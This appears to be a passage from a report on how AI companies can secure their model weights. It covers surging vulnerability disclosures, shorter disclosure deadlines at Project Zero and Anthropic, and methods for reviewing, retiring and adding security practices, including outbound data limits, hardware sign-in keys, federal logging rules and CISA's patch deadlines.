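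An intruder can also enter and leave between two half-yearly reviews. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated, the median intruder went unnoticed for 122 days, and some stayed for nearly 400. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, and Kutscher recommends keeping them much longer. If a company reviews its defenses every six months but deletes its logs after 90 days, about half the records for that period will be gone by the time of the review.

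### How many flaws become public

Security teams also have many more flaws to deal with. Most published flaws receive a numbered record in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted the high- and critical-severity records published by 21 major software and hardware organizations. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the highest monthly count had been about 490. The count was about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July.

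Counts for all reporting organizations are larger. The table adds together the high and critical records in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), as updated on December 5.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June | 1,359 | 4,125 |
| July | 1,667 | 5,421 |
| August | 1,499 | 7,045 |
| September | 1,570 | 7,748 |
| October | 1,718 | 8,492 |
| November | 1,245 | 7,995 |
| Total | 9,058 | 40,826 |

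A company that reviewed its security at the end of May 2026 and again at the end of November would have missed more than 40,000 severe flaws in between. Most would have been in products it didn't use, but if even 1% affected its systems, it would have had to deal with more than two a day.

The totals count published flaws, not all those discovered, and they may have risen partly because more people are looking. Some organizations also report more freely than others. Linux, for example, began filing records in 2024 for thousands of minor repairs to older versions. The organization that files a record usually sets its severity score and may revise it later. The catalog omits a company's own mistakes, such as an account with too much access, and flaws that finders are still keeping private.

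### How many get fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By November 2, 2026, the company had privately disclosed 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
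| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Not every finding went through every stage. Anthropic reported 3,225 of them directly, without the outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. The 12% also understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix, because some maintainers had only just received the reports. But it can include flaws whose fixes few users have installed, because Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers release a fix.

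Much of the delay comes before anyone tells the maintainer about a flaw. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but they had checked only about one in six. Anthropic describes human checking as the slowest step and says it has also confirmed many flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. These flaws stay secret while nobody works on a fix, and someone else could find them in the meantime.

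Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, criticized an early version of the dashboard in June 2026. The accompanying announcement mentioned 88 published advisories, but the ledger of individual flaws showed only 27 fixes and hadn't changed in nearly three weeks. The ledger also lacked a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to introduce Mythos Preview's abilities. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication, and Garrity wondered whether Anthropic would publish the 168 due within the next month.

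Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw and many other records, but it has had less success with the deadline. In November, it said it was still keeping private some severe flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The backlog has also grown. In June, Garrity counted 23,019 possible flaws and 1,596 reports to maintainers. By November, Anthropic had added nearly 15,000 possible flaws and about 3,500 reports, so its models were finding possible flaws roughly four times as fast as people were reporting them to maintainers.

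The dashboard is still useful for checking what Anthropic knew. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company hasn't altered it. A company could also publish hashes of its half-yearly review findings so that it could later prove it hadn't rewritten them.

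After a vendor releases a fix, its customers still have to install it. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop, and found that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, compared with 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations typically had 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before.

Qualys, a security company that supplied repair records to Verizon, counts each flaw on each machine separately (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Of these instances, 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024, and about 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. The median repair took nine days.

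The two sets of figures are compatible. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers with the same flaw and repairs 9,900 of them in nine days. By Qualys's count it has done 99% of the work quickly, but it hasn't fully fixed the flaw, and an attacker can still target any of the other 100 servers. The full-repair figure is more useful to a company protecting model weights, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired server to reach them.

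Abbasi argues that more staff won't close the gap and that companies need automatic repair. Qualys sells tools for this, so it benefits from that conclusion. The records offer some support, since organizations repaired more flaws than ever in 2025 and still fell behind. The number of listed flaws on their machines had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some of that growth could come from Qualys scanning more machines, but more scanning wouldn't by itself raise the shares of flaws that remained unfixed.

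Weak configurations can last even longer. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions in outside suppliers' cloud accounts. A twice-yearly review could shorten that considerably. It is far too slow for exploited server flaws, but it suits problems that would otherwise go unchecked for most of a year.

### Shorter deadlines for publication

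Since 2021, Project Zero had given vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and then users another 30 days to install the fix before publishing the flaw. Silvanovich announced on November 13, 2026 that the team was dropping the extra 30 days, because attackers can now work out a flaw from the fix almost immediately. Three days later Anthropic announced its own changes, which apply to flaws it reports from January 1, 2027.

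| Period | Project Zero publishes after | Anthropic's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | Up to 90 days, plus 30 for installation | 90 days |
| From November 13, 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| From January 1, 2027 | 90 days | 30 days for severe flaws, 45 for others |
| From February 2, 2027 | 60 days | No further change announced |
| From January 3, 2028 | 30 days | No further change announced |

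Both organizations allow only seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and neither changed that rule in November.

Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* makes a flaw's details public on day 90, whether the vendor fixed it early, on the last day or not at all. A vendor that finishes on day 47 leaves its users 43 days to install the fix before then, and one that finishes on day 90 leaves them none. The team also wanted to stop arguing with vendors about whether a flaw was really fixed. It no longer has time for those discussions because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

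Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* leaves more room for judgment. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. It will also negotiate a separate schedule for software that is hard to update and for flaws in internet standards. The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic didn't give the deadline for those.

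Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. This wait is harder to justify after Anthropic's own tests, in which its model built an exploit from the fix alone, but it may still hold back attackers who lack a capable model or the money to run one. The policy is also confusing, a complaint Garrity made about the previous version. Under one sentence, Anthropic shares details at the deadline or when a fix comes out, whichever is earlier, but under another it waits 30 days after the fix. These are consistent only if the earlier publication is a summary.

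The organizations also disagree about severity. Anthropic gives maintainers less time for severe flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage an attacker can do but not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. That is a good reason not to assume that a minor flaw will stay secret. But a maintainer with 20 reports and time for five should still start with the ones that could do the most damage, which Anthropic's two deadlines encourage.

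### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users to published flaws before vendors had learned to work faster. They also feared having to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones that came without a deadline. Some vendors might decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero accepted some of these concerns and spread the reduction over more than a year, hoping that vendors would learn to fix all their flaws faster, including those that others report.

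A fixed deadline still pressures a vendor to finish the reports that have one, even if other reports describe more dangerous flaws. In Infosecurity Magazine, Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys called the vendors' objection fair but said that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. His argument is strongest for flaws that attackers are likely to find before the deadline. For an obscure flaw that would otherwise have stayed secret for years, publishing before the fix could do more harm than waiting.

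The change may be hardest for volunteers. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31.

That record is impressive but hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 12%. Project Zero checks its reports carefully and sends only flaws with a demonstrated effect on security. Anthropic sends many more, an average of over seven per project, and some have had no outside check. A maintainer who can fix one well-documented flaw in a month may not manage ten. Anthropic promises to suggest a fix where possible and to agree on a pace before sending a project a large batch, which may matter more to a volunteer than the number of days allowed for a fix.

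As in the deadline model discussed earlier, a shorter deadline helps only if the vendor can still work faster. AI tools that write fixes should make a 30-day deadline realistic for more projects, but they can't do much for a device whose owner updates it only once a year.

### What an AI company should expect

AI companies depend on much of the software in these counts. Anthropic has published flaws that its models found in the Linux kernel, the web server nginx, and runc, a program that starts containers. The runc flaw let a malicious container write to files on the host machine. Nvidia is one of the 21 organizations in Epoch AI's count.

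Once Project Zero's 30-day deadline takes effect, a flaw it reports to a vendor on January 15, 2028 will become public on February 14. A company that held a review in early January would not discuss the flaw until its next review in July. Milenkovic points out that even monthly patching will be slower than disclosure. The company therefore needs a daily process that installs fixes for exposed systems as they arrive.

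An AI company also has to prepare for flaws to be published before a fix exists. The finder warns the vendor but not its customers, so the company may learn about a flaw at the same time as attackers. Project Zero provides some warning by listing the vendor, product and report date soon after each report. If a reviewer sees a listing for the company's brand of network equipment, they can add the disclosure period to the report date to work out when the flaw will be published. The list doesn't reveal what is wrong, but engineers can check in advance whether they could disconnect the equipment or limit who can reach it. Anthropic's ledger is less helpful because it omits the project's name until the disclosure period ends.

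Engineers can usually update inference servers a few at a time, but installing a new Linux kernel on a training cluster may mean stopping a run that has lasted for weeks. If the run saves checkpoints often, the company loses little progress by restarting, so it should plan for interruptions before the run begins. Server firmware is harder to update because the manufacturer may need more than 30 days to supply a fix. Project Zero has granted only five exceptions to its deadlines in 12 years, including one for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, so a company shouldn't count on getting one.

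The half-yearly review can then examine how well the daily process works. For each flaw that attackers have exploited since the last review, reviewers can check how long the company took to repair the last affected machine, not just the typical one. If the last repair regularly comes weeks after publication, the company needs to change a practice, even if it eventually fixed every flaw on the list.

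## How a half-yearly review retires a practice and adds another

The half-yearly reviewers have to decide whether practices such as a company's password rules are worth keeping, because daily patching doesn't show this. Three NIST guides cover much of the method. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* (2022), a companion to NIST's catalog of controls, explains how to assess a practice. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* covers how often to check each practice and how to respond to problems. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024) covers what to measure and how to record it.

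None of the three sets out how to retire a practice. The monitoring guide's responses to a problem include adding or modifying practices, checking them more often and accepting the risk. The measurement guide has organizations retire outdated measurements, but not the practices they measure. An earlier edition of that guide, *Performance Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Chew, Swanson and colleagues, 2008), came closer by presenting measurement as a way to identify "nonproductive controls". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, recommends periodic reviews in *Foundational Security Practices* but gives no procedure for dropping a practice. A company therefore has to decide for itself how much evidence it needs to retire a practice and how to do so safely.

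### A record for every practice

Reviewers need a register with one entry per practice. NIST's measurement guide lists fields for documenting a measurement, including the goal, formula, target, data source and people responsible. A company can reuse these fields and add the practice's cost and the attack it should stop. At an invented company with 3,000 employees, one entry might look like this.

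| Field | Entry for forced password changes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Lock out anyone who has stolen a password |
| Attack | Signing in with a stolen password |
| Other practices against this attack | Sign-in codes, phishing training |
| Owner | Head of the accounts team |
| Yearly cost | 2,000 hours of staff time |
| Measure of success | Share of new passwords that are not near-copies of the old ones |
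| Target | 95% |
| Last test | None |

The measure of success is the hardest field to fill in. The accounts team could easily report that 99% of staff changed their passwords on time, but that measures only implementation, meaning whether people follow the rule. A measure of effectiveness has to show whether the rule makes a stolen password useless. NIST also recommends that, where possible, different people collect and own the data. An owner whose budget depends on a practice has a reason to choose numbers that make it look good.

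Reviewing all 300 entries in a register every six months would mean examining about 12 a week, more than most teams could test properly. NIST's monitoring guide suggests checking a practice more often if it changes frequently, performs a critical function or has a known weakness. In one of its examples, weekly checks of an equipment inventory find very few changes over six months, so the organization may reduce them to every two weeks or every month. If suspicious events in the logs increase over six months, staff should read the logs more often. Each half-yearly review can end with adjustments like these.

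### Gathering and grading the evidence

Before a review, staff collect incidents, test results and near misses, which are attacks that one practice stopped after another failed. Near misses are especially useful because they show which practices an attacker got past. If a laptop blocks a malicious program that arrived by email, the email filter has failed and the rule allowing only approved programs has worked. But NIST warns against relying on an incident database that only a few parts of an organization report to. A team with no reported incidents may be safe, or it may have stopped reporting. After a serious incident, the second volume of NIST's guide recommends asking which existing measurements could have predicted it and which new ones would have helped.

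Assessors can examine documents and settings, interview staff or test the practice itself. NIST wants them to check whether a practice is set up correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. Forced password changes can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third, as they did at the University of North Carolina, where a program guessed many new passwords from the old ones.

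A company can make its own scale for ranking this evidence, since NIST's guides don't provide one. Randomized trials and repeated, realistic attacks on the company's own systems would get the highest grade. Trials at other organizations would come next, then comparisons such as insurers' claims data, and finally opinion and long custom. A practice shouldn't get a higher grade just because a standard requires it, since the standard may be based only on opinion.

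Tests also need enough repetitions. If testers stage ten thefts and an alarm detects all ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it detects 30 out of 30, the rate is probably at least 90%.

The more a company would lose by wrongly retiring a practice, the more evidence it needs before doing so. Suppose a practice costs $300,000 a year and a theft of the weights would cost $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4. The practice is worth its price if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by about 0.4 percentage points. No company could measure such a small difference directly. Reviewers should therefore demand strong evidence from tests before retiring anything that protects the weights, though weak evidence may be enough to drop a minor rule about office keys.

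### Why a quiet six months proves little

Six months without a theft is weak evidence about whether a practice works. Managers may argue that it works because nobody has broken in, or that it is useless because it has never caught anyone, but the quiet period barely supports either claim. Suppose reviewers think a practice is equally likely to do nothing or to halve the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%. After six months without a theft, they should raise the probability that it works from 50% to only about 50.1%, because a quiet half-year was very likely either way.

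A staged attack is far more informative. Suppose a working alarm detects 90% of staged thefts, a broken one detects none, and reviewers again start with a 50% probability that the alarm works. One missed theft lowers that probability to 9%, and one detected theft raises it to 100%. NIST compares measurements from untested practices to readings from a broken or uncalibrated scale.

Reviewers can also read too much into a single incident. NIST warns of recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. A practice that failed to stop a break-in last month isn't necessarily useless, since it may have stopped many other attempts that nobody recorded.

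### Testing overlapping practices together

Two practices may each look unnecessary because either one can make up for the other's absence. Suppose a company has an alarm for unusual outbound traffic and a limit on how fast data can leave. On a copy of the network, testers try to steal a dummy file 100 times with each combination of the two controls on or off, and count how many thefts they complete before staff stop them. The results here are invented.

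| Thefts completed out of 100 | Speed limit on | Speed limit off |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm on** | 3 | 6 |
| **Alarm off** | 8 | 92 |

Turning off just the alarm raises the number of thefts only from three to eight, because the limit makes copying so slow that staff usually notice it during routine log checks. Turning off just the limit raises the number to six. Reviewers who tested each practice separately might conclude that each is unnecessary and retire both. Thieves would then succeed 92 times out of 100.

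Testing every combination of practices soon becomes impractical, because ten practices have 1,024 combinations. The register reduces the work, since reviewers need to combine only practices that address the same attack. They can start with pairs, of which ten practices have 45. The company shouldn't retire both practices in a pair in the same half-year until testers have tried them together.

### Deciding what to do

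If a practice is set up incorrectly, reviewers should have it fixed and test it again, because testing a broken practice shows little about how well a working one would do. If it works as intended but attackers still get past it, reviewers can change or retire it. They can also retire a practice that works if joint tests show that cheaper ones already stop the same attacks. If testers get past every existing practice, the company needs a new one.

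Before the company retires a practice, its lawyers check whether a law, a contract or a published promise requires it. HIPAA may require training that has little effect, and a customer's contract may still specify password changes every 90 days. If the practice appears in the company's SB 53 framework, the company may have to announce the change. Sometimes the company will have to keep a poor practice for a few accounts while it renegotiates a contract.

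### Withdrawing a practice gradually

Under NIST's monitoring guide, organizations test changes in a separate environment before making them. That environment has no ordinary employees or real attackers, so retiring a practice also calls for a trial in normal operations, which NIST does not describe. The company can first withdraw the practice from a randomly chosen tenth of its teams or machines and compare them with the rest. It shouldn't start with the systems that hold the weights. It also has to keep an intruder who enters through the test group from reaching other teams and machines, or the trial will weaken the whole network.

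Reviewers should write down in advance what would make them restore the retired practice, such as twice as many accounts being compromised in the test group as elsewhere, or the replacement failing. Someone on duty needs the authority to restore it without waiting for a meeting. The company should keep the necessary software and settings until at least the next review. Engineers should also rehearse turning the practice back on, so that they find out beforehand if it would take as long as three months.

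When a company adopts a practice, it can also set a condition for dropping it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes protections that the company introduced as a precaution with its Claude Opus 4 model, including more than 100 new security practices. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it determined that the model wasn't capable enough to need them. Because it stated this condition at the start, it could later drop an expensive protection without breaking a promise.

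The register should record the decision, the evidence and any disagreement. Staff who join two years later need to know whether a practice was retired because it failed, cost too much or duplicated another. If it was a duplicate, they may have to bring it back when they retire the other.

### One company's six months

The invented company with 3,000 employees holds its reviews in January and July. At the start of the year, it requires password changes every 90 days, sign-in codes from a phone app and an hour of phishing training each year. It does not limit data leaving the storage that holds its model weights.

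In October, the accounts team added a check to the page where staff change their passwords. By January, 64% of new passwords differed from the old one by no more than two characters, so the password-change rule is far from its 95% target. The reviewers want to retire the rule, but the sign-in codes are weak too, because a fake website can collect the code along with the password and pass both to the real site within seconds.

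They replace the codes with phishing-resistant sign-in, which the Frontier Model Forum recommends. Each employee registers a small hardware key, which creates a pair of matching numbers. The key keeps the private number and gives the public one to the company's server. At each sign-in, the server sends a random challenge, and the employee touches the key to sign it. The signature also covers the address of the website open in the browser. The server checks the signature with the public number. A fake site has a different address, so the server rejects any signature collected there.

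In February, the company gives each employee two $50 keys, at a total cost of $300,000. Once an employee's keys work, the company turns off their old codes, since an attacker would otherwise target those weaker codes.

The reviewers also want to reduce training to 15 minutes a year, while keeping the warnings on suspicious emails and the button for reporting them. Forced password changes and training both address stolen passwords, so they test the two withdrawals together. In March, the company randomly divides its teams into four groups:

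- forced changes and full training
- forced changes and short training
- no forced changes and full training
- no forced changes and short training

The keys already protect everyone, so the reviewers are willing to withdraw each practice from half the staff instead of a tenth. The lawyers make two exceptions. Employees who handle medical records keep the full course, and 40 accounts covered by an old customer contract keep the 90-day rule.

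By June, 11% of people with short training have clicked on a simulated phishing email, compared with 10% of those with full training. With about 1,500 people in each group, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The trial rules out a large increase in clicks but not a small one. NIST cautions that a badly designed phishing test can give misleading results, so the reviewers check that both groups received equally difficult emails.

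The hired testers then receive the current passwords of 60 volunteers and fail to sign in to any of their accounts, because they don't have the keys. But in three of 20 calls to the help desk, a tester who claims to have lost a key persuades the staff to reset the account. From then on, anyone who loses both keys has to collect a replacement in person. This doesn't stop malicious software on a laptop from using the open session after the owner has signed in with a key.

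The outbound limit takes longer to prepare. Anthropic calls its own version preliminary and more experimental than its other protections. The limit works because model weights are large, so stealing them over a slow connection takes a long time. The time equals the file size divided by the connection speed. For two terabytes of weights, the times are as follows.

| Outbound speed | Time to copy the weights |
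|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

The company's engineers begin by spending four weeks recording everything that leaves the weight storage. Anthropic found this part of the work valuable in itself, because understanding how data left its systems also improved its ability to detect attacks. Ordinary traffic at the invented company averages 30 gigabytes a day, or about 3 megabits per second, so a limit of 10 megabits per second would leave room for it.

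A patient thief could still send 20 gigabytes a day and finish in 100 days. The median intruder in Mandiant's espionage cases went unnoticed for 122 days. The engineers therefore add an alarm that tracks the total sent over several weeks as well as the speed.

In May, they enforce the limit on one storage cluster, and it immediately blocks a legitimate transfer of weights to another site. The company creates an exception that requires two people's approval and expires automatically. Anthropic similarly requires an employee who wants access to its weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary.

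In June, the testers try 30 times to copy a dummy file out of the storage. The limit slows 24 attempts, but the other six go out through the management network, which the limit doesn't cover. The engineers extend the limit to that network and repeat the tests. Anthropic lists reducing exceptions and bypasses among its own next steps, and expects it may eventually have to cut weight storage off from outside networks altogether.

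At the July review, the company retires forced changes for everyone except the 40 accounts and adopts the shorter training. Together these save 4,250 hours a year, worth $425,000 at $100 an hour. The reviewers keep the hardware keys and extend the outbound limit to every storage cluster.

They also agree on when to reverse these decisions. If staff report a quarter fewer suspicious emails, the company will bring back the longer training. If a flaw in the hardware keys forces the company to turn them off for more than a week, it will bring back the old codes and password changes, but with randomly generated passwords. The company will still change any password immediately if there is evidence that someone has stolen it.

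### The federal logging rule

The US government retired a much larger practice in May 2026. Five years earlier, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued memorandum M-21-31, which told federal agencies to keep detailed logs of activity on their systems. Agencies had to store the logs for 30 months, according to Splunk, which sells software for handling them. Government auditors found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline to comply, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

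*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14; Vought, 2026) withdrew and replaced that memorandum. Vought, OMB's director, wrote that some of the old requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use, had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective" for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must support 11 activities, such as working out who did something and how an attacker got in.

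In its detailed guidance, CISA asks whether staff can use their logs to catch and reconstruct an attack, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. That is closer to measuring effectiveness than counting how many months of logs are stored.

The missed deadline is good evidence that the old rule was hard to follow, but it doesn't show that old logs were useless. Some intruders in Mandiant's cases stayed for nearly 400 days. An agency that deletes its logs after a year would lose those from the first month of such an intrusion, perhaps including the record of how it began. If OMB later brought back the 30-month rule, the logs deleted in the meantime would still be gone. A company that wants to store logs for less time should begin with the types its investigators have never used.

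OMB withdrew the rule all at once and set no condition for restoring it. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) notes that M-21-31 ended everywhere on May 22, while the deadlines in M-26-14 depended on CISA's guidance, which came out on August 20. Agencies then had until November 18 to submit a plan, and they have until July 6, 2027 to reach the Advanced level. That level requires only three months of searchable logs, although the new minimum is six months. Only the highest level requires six, and it has no deadline.

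The new memorandum requires CISA to reconsider its guidance at least once a year and gives agencies 30 days to revise their plans after an update. OMB has also lifted 59 redundant or outdated requirements, after which it told agencies to review their own management guidance regularly and report their progress publicly (OMB, 2018). In January 2026 it withdrew two memoranda about the security of software that agencies buy, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

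### Making changes without revealing weaknesses

M-26-14 is public, but each agency sends OMB and CISA its own logging plan, including the steps it still has to take. An AI company can similarly publish its principles and keep the details in a private annex.

| Practice | Public text | Private annex |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Staff sign in with phishing-resistant hardware keys | Accounts without keys; how staff replace lost ones |
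| Passwords | Staff change passwords only after signs of theft | Accounts that still follow the old rule |
| Training | All staff receive short training every year | Teams that click most often |
| Outbound data | The company limits data leaving its weight storage | Speeds, alarm settings, exceptions and networks not yet covered |

Anthropic's account of its outbound limits is a good model for the public text. In it, Anthropic explains what the limits are for and admits that they are unfinished, but doesn't give any speeds.

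The register needs strong protection because it would show a thief which practices don't work. NIST recommends protecting measurement data at the same level as the system it describes. A company should also limit how many people can read the whole register, since most owners need to see only their own entries. If each reader has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, whether on purpose or through a stolen account, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18% with 20 readers and 87% with 200.

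If a company publishes a new rule about server controllers between reviews, readers may guess that it has just found a problem with them. The company reveals less if it announces all its changes together after each review, once engineers have finished the work. Only the announcement should wait, since delaying the repair would help attackers. SB 53 limits this wait to 30 days for material changes to a company's framework.

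Attackers can also find clues in a company's purchases and job advertisements. A supplier that receives an order for 6,000 hardware keys can infer that staff probably don't have them yet. An advertisement for someone to build a monitor for outbound traffic suggests that the company doesn't have one. The company could advertise for a network security engineer instead and describe the project at the interview. Purchases are harder to disguise, so the company should install the equipment soon after it arrives.

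Readers can also compare two versions of a published policy, and a deleted sentence may reveal a protection the company has dropped. If the company rewrites the whole passage, the deletion is harder to spot, but so are changes the public has good reason to know about.

Attackers can sometimes learn where to look from the policy itself. The policy Anthropic followed in May 2025 did not require its protections to stop employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. A spy could conclude that these employees were worth approaching. But if the policy had not stated this exception, outsiders might have thought the company was promising more than it was.

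### Whether outsiders can check

If nobody outside the company can see the annex, the company could drop a protection to save money and claim that it can't explain why for security reasons. Even a detailed public policy doesn't fully solve this. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an outside critic argued that Anthropic probably fell short of its own standard, based on its published list of the attackers it meant to stop. Readers could follow the argument but couldn't inspect Anthropic's systems to check it.

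A company can make secret changes somewhat easier to check by publishing how many practices it retired, changed and added in each half-year, grouped by general purpose. If it retired nine protections against insiders and added none, customers would know to ask why. It could also publish hashes of its private decisions, as it could for review findings, although a hash can't show that the company gave its real reasons.

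Each private entry should also have a release date, which the company could postpone only if a senior manager explained the delay in writing. Otherwise staff might keep entries secret long after the danger had passed. None of this shows whether the annex matches the systems it describes, so an outside auditor or regulator would need access to both to check.

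## Emergency updates for flaws already being exploited

A company needs an emergency procedure that staff can start on any day for flaws that attackers exploit between reviews. It has to make most of the decisions in advance, because attacks may begin only a few hours after the first news of a flaw. In October and November 2026, news of serious flaws in PHP and Java, two of the most widely used programming languages, leaked before the fixes were out.

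### From the first warning to the next review

A company should use the emergency procedure when it has evidence that attackers are using a flaw, or probably will within days, and that the flaw affects a system they can reach or one that protects the model weights. If every severe flaw triggered the procedure, the company would have an emergency almost every day. The evidence may come from CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, a vendor's warning, a leak or the company's own alarms. The company shouldn't wait for an attack on its own network, because a thief may need only one attempt.

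Someone on duty must be able to stop a service or a training run at any hour without asking an executive. A mistaken stop wastes some computing time, but nobody can get stolen weights back. Stopping a system should therefore take one person and restarting it two, so that a manager worried about a deadline can't restart it alone. Managers also have to accept some false alarms, or the person on duty will hesitate to stop a system.

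Engineers then cut the affected machines off from the internet and from the stored weights. They should leave the machines switched on if they can, since the memory may contain traces of an intruder that are lost when the power goes off. The chips in a training cluster exchange data mainly with one another, so a training run may be able to continue with its outside connections closed.

Until a fix is ready, engineers can reduce the risk, for example by turning off the vulnerable feature or blocking suspicious requests. When the fix arrives, they install it on a few machines to check that it works, then on the machines attackers can reach most easily.

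A fix doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Investigators have to search logs from well before the flaw was announced, and engineers should replace any keys stored on the affected machines. If an intruder got into any machines, engineers should rebuild them from a clean copy. They can then reconnect the machines in stages while watching outgoing traffic.

Finally, the team writes a short report for the next half-yearly review. It records when staff learned of the flaw, when they isolated the machines and when they repaired the last one, along with any practice that failed. It also lists every temporary measure still in place, so the reviewers can remove it or make it permanent.

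### Why a fix takes time

A vendor that learns of a flaw has to confirm the report, write a fix and test it. Outside partners, such as mobile phone carriers, may have to approve the update. Users then have to receive and install it, often with a restart. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, explains that testing and delivery cause most of the delay in an emergency. Vendors usually confirm an urgent flaw and write the fix quickly, and partners tend to make exceptions.

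Vendors test carefully because a faulty update can do more damage than the flaw. In the worst case it "bricks" a device, which then can't work properly or receive another update. Vendors often send an update to a few users at a time so they can stop if something breaks. Many devices also check for updates only at set intervals. If they check once a day, some will wait almost 24 hours after the fix is ready.

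Some large vendors have faster systems ready for emergencies. One is the feature flag, a setting on the vendor's server that turns part of a program on or off for every user. Apple used one in 2019 to disable group calls in FaceTime after a flaw let callers eavesdrop. A vendor can test its program in advance with the flag on and off, so it doesn't have to send out untested code in an emergency. Changing the flag also involves very little data and reaches users quickly.

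Meta builds two versions of its video-calling library into one program and uses a flag to choose between them. If a new version causes problems, Meta can switch users back to the old one, so it can release updates with less testing. Silvanovich suggests vendors could also include two different libraries that do the same job, then switch to the other if attackers exploit a flaw in one.

An AI company could keep a second program ready to take over requests at its inference gateway. An older version of the same program would help less, because both versions may have the same long-standing flaw. The company would also have to protect the mechanism for switching between programs, since an intruder who controlled it could turn off defenses.

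### CISA's deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on June 10, gives US civilian federal agencies a detailed rule for deciding which fixes are urgent. It revokes two older directives, as Toulas (2026) reports in *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days*. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered systems reachable from the internet, and BOD 22-01, from 2021, created the catalog of exploited flaws.

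An agency needs the answers to four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws?
- Can attackers automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does exploiting it give them total control, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a CVE number, so each agency only has to work out whether outsiders can reach the machine. CISA (2026) also requires agencies to confirm their lists of exposed internet addresses every quarter, because an unlisted machine won't get the right deadline.

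The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| Can outsiders reach it? | Can attackers automate it? | Not in catalog, partial control | Not in catalog, total control | In catalog, partial control | In catalog, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
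| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. "Check" means staff must also look for signs that an attacker got in before the fix was installed.

Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting these deadlines, so nobody yet knows how many will. FedRAMP (2026) set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. An AI company that sells to the government through an approved cloud service may therefore have to follow a version of the directive, even though the directive doesn't bind companies directly.

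CISA expects the short deadlines to be manageable because they will apply to few flaws. At one large agency it studied, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalog, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

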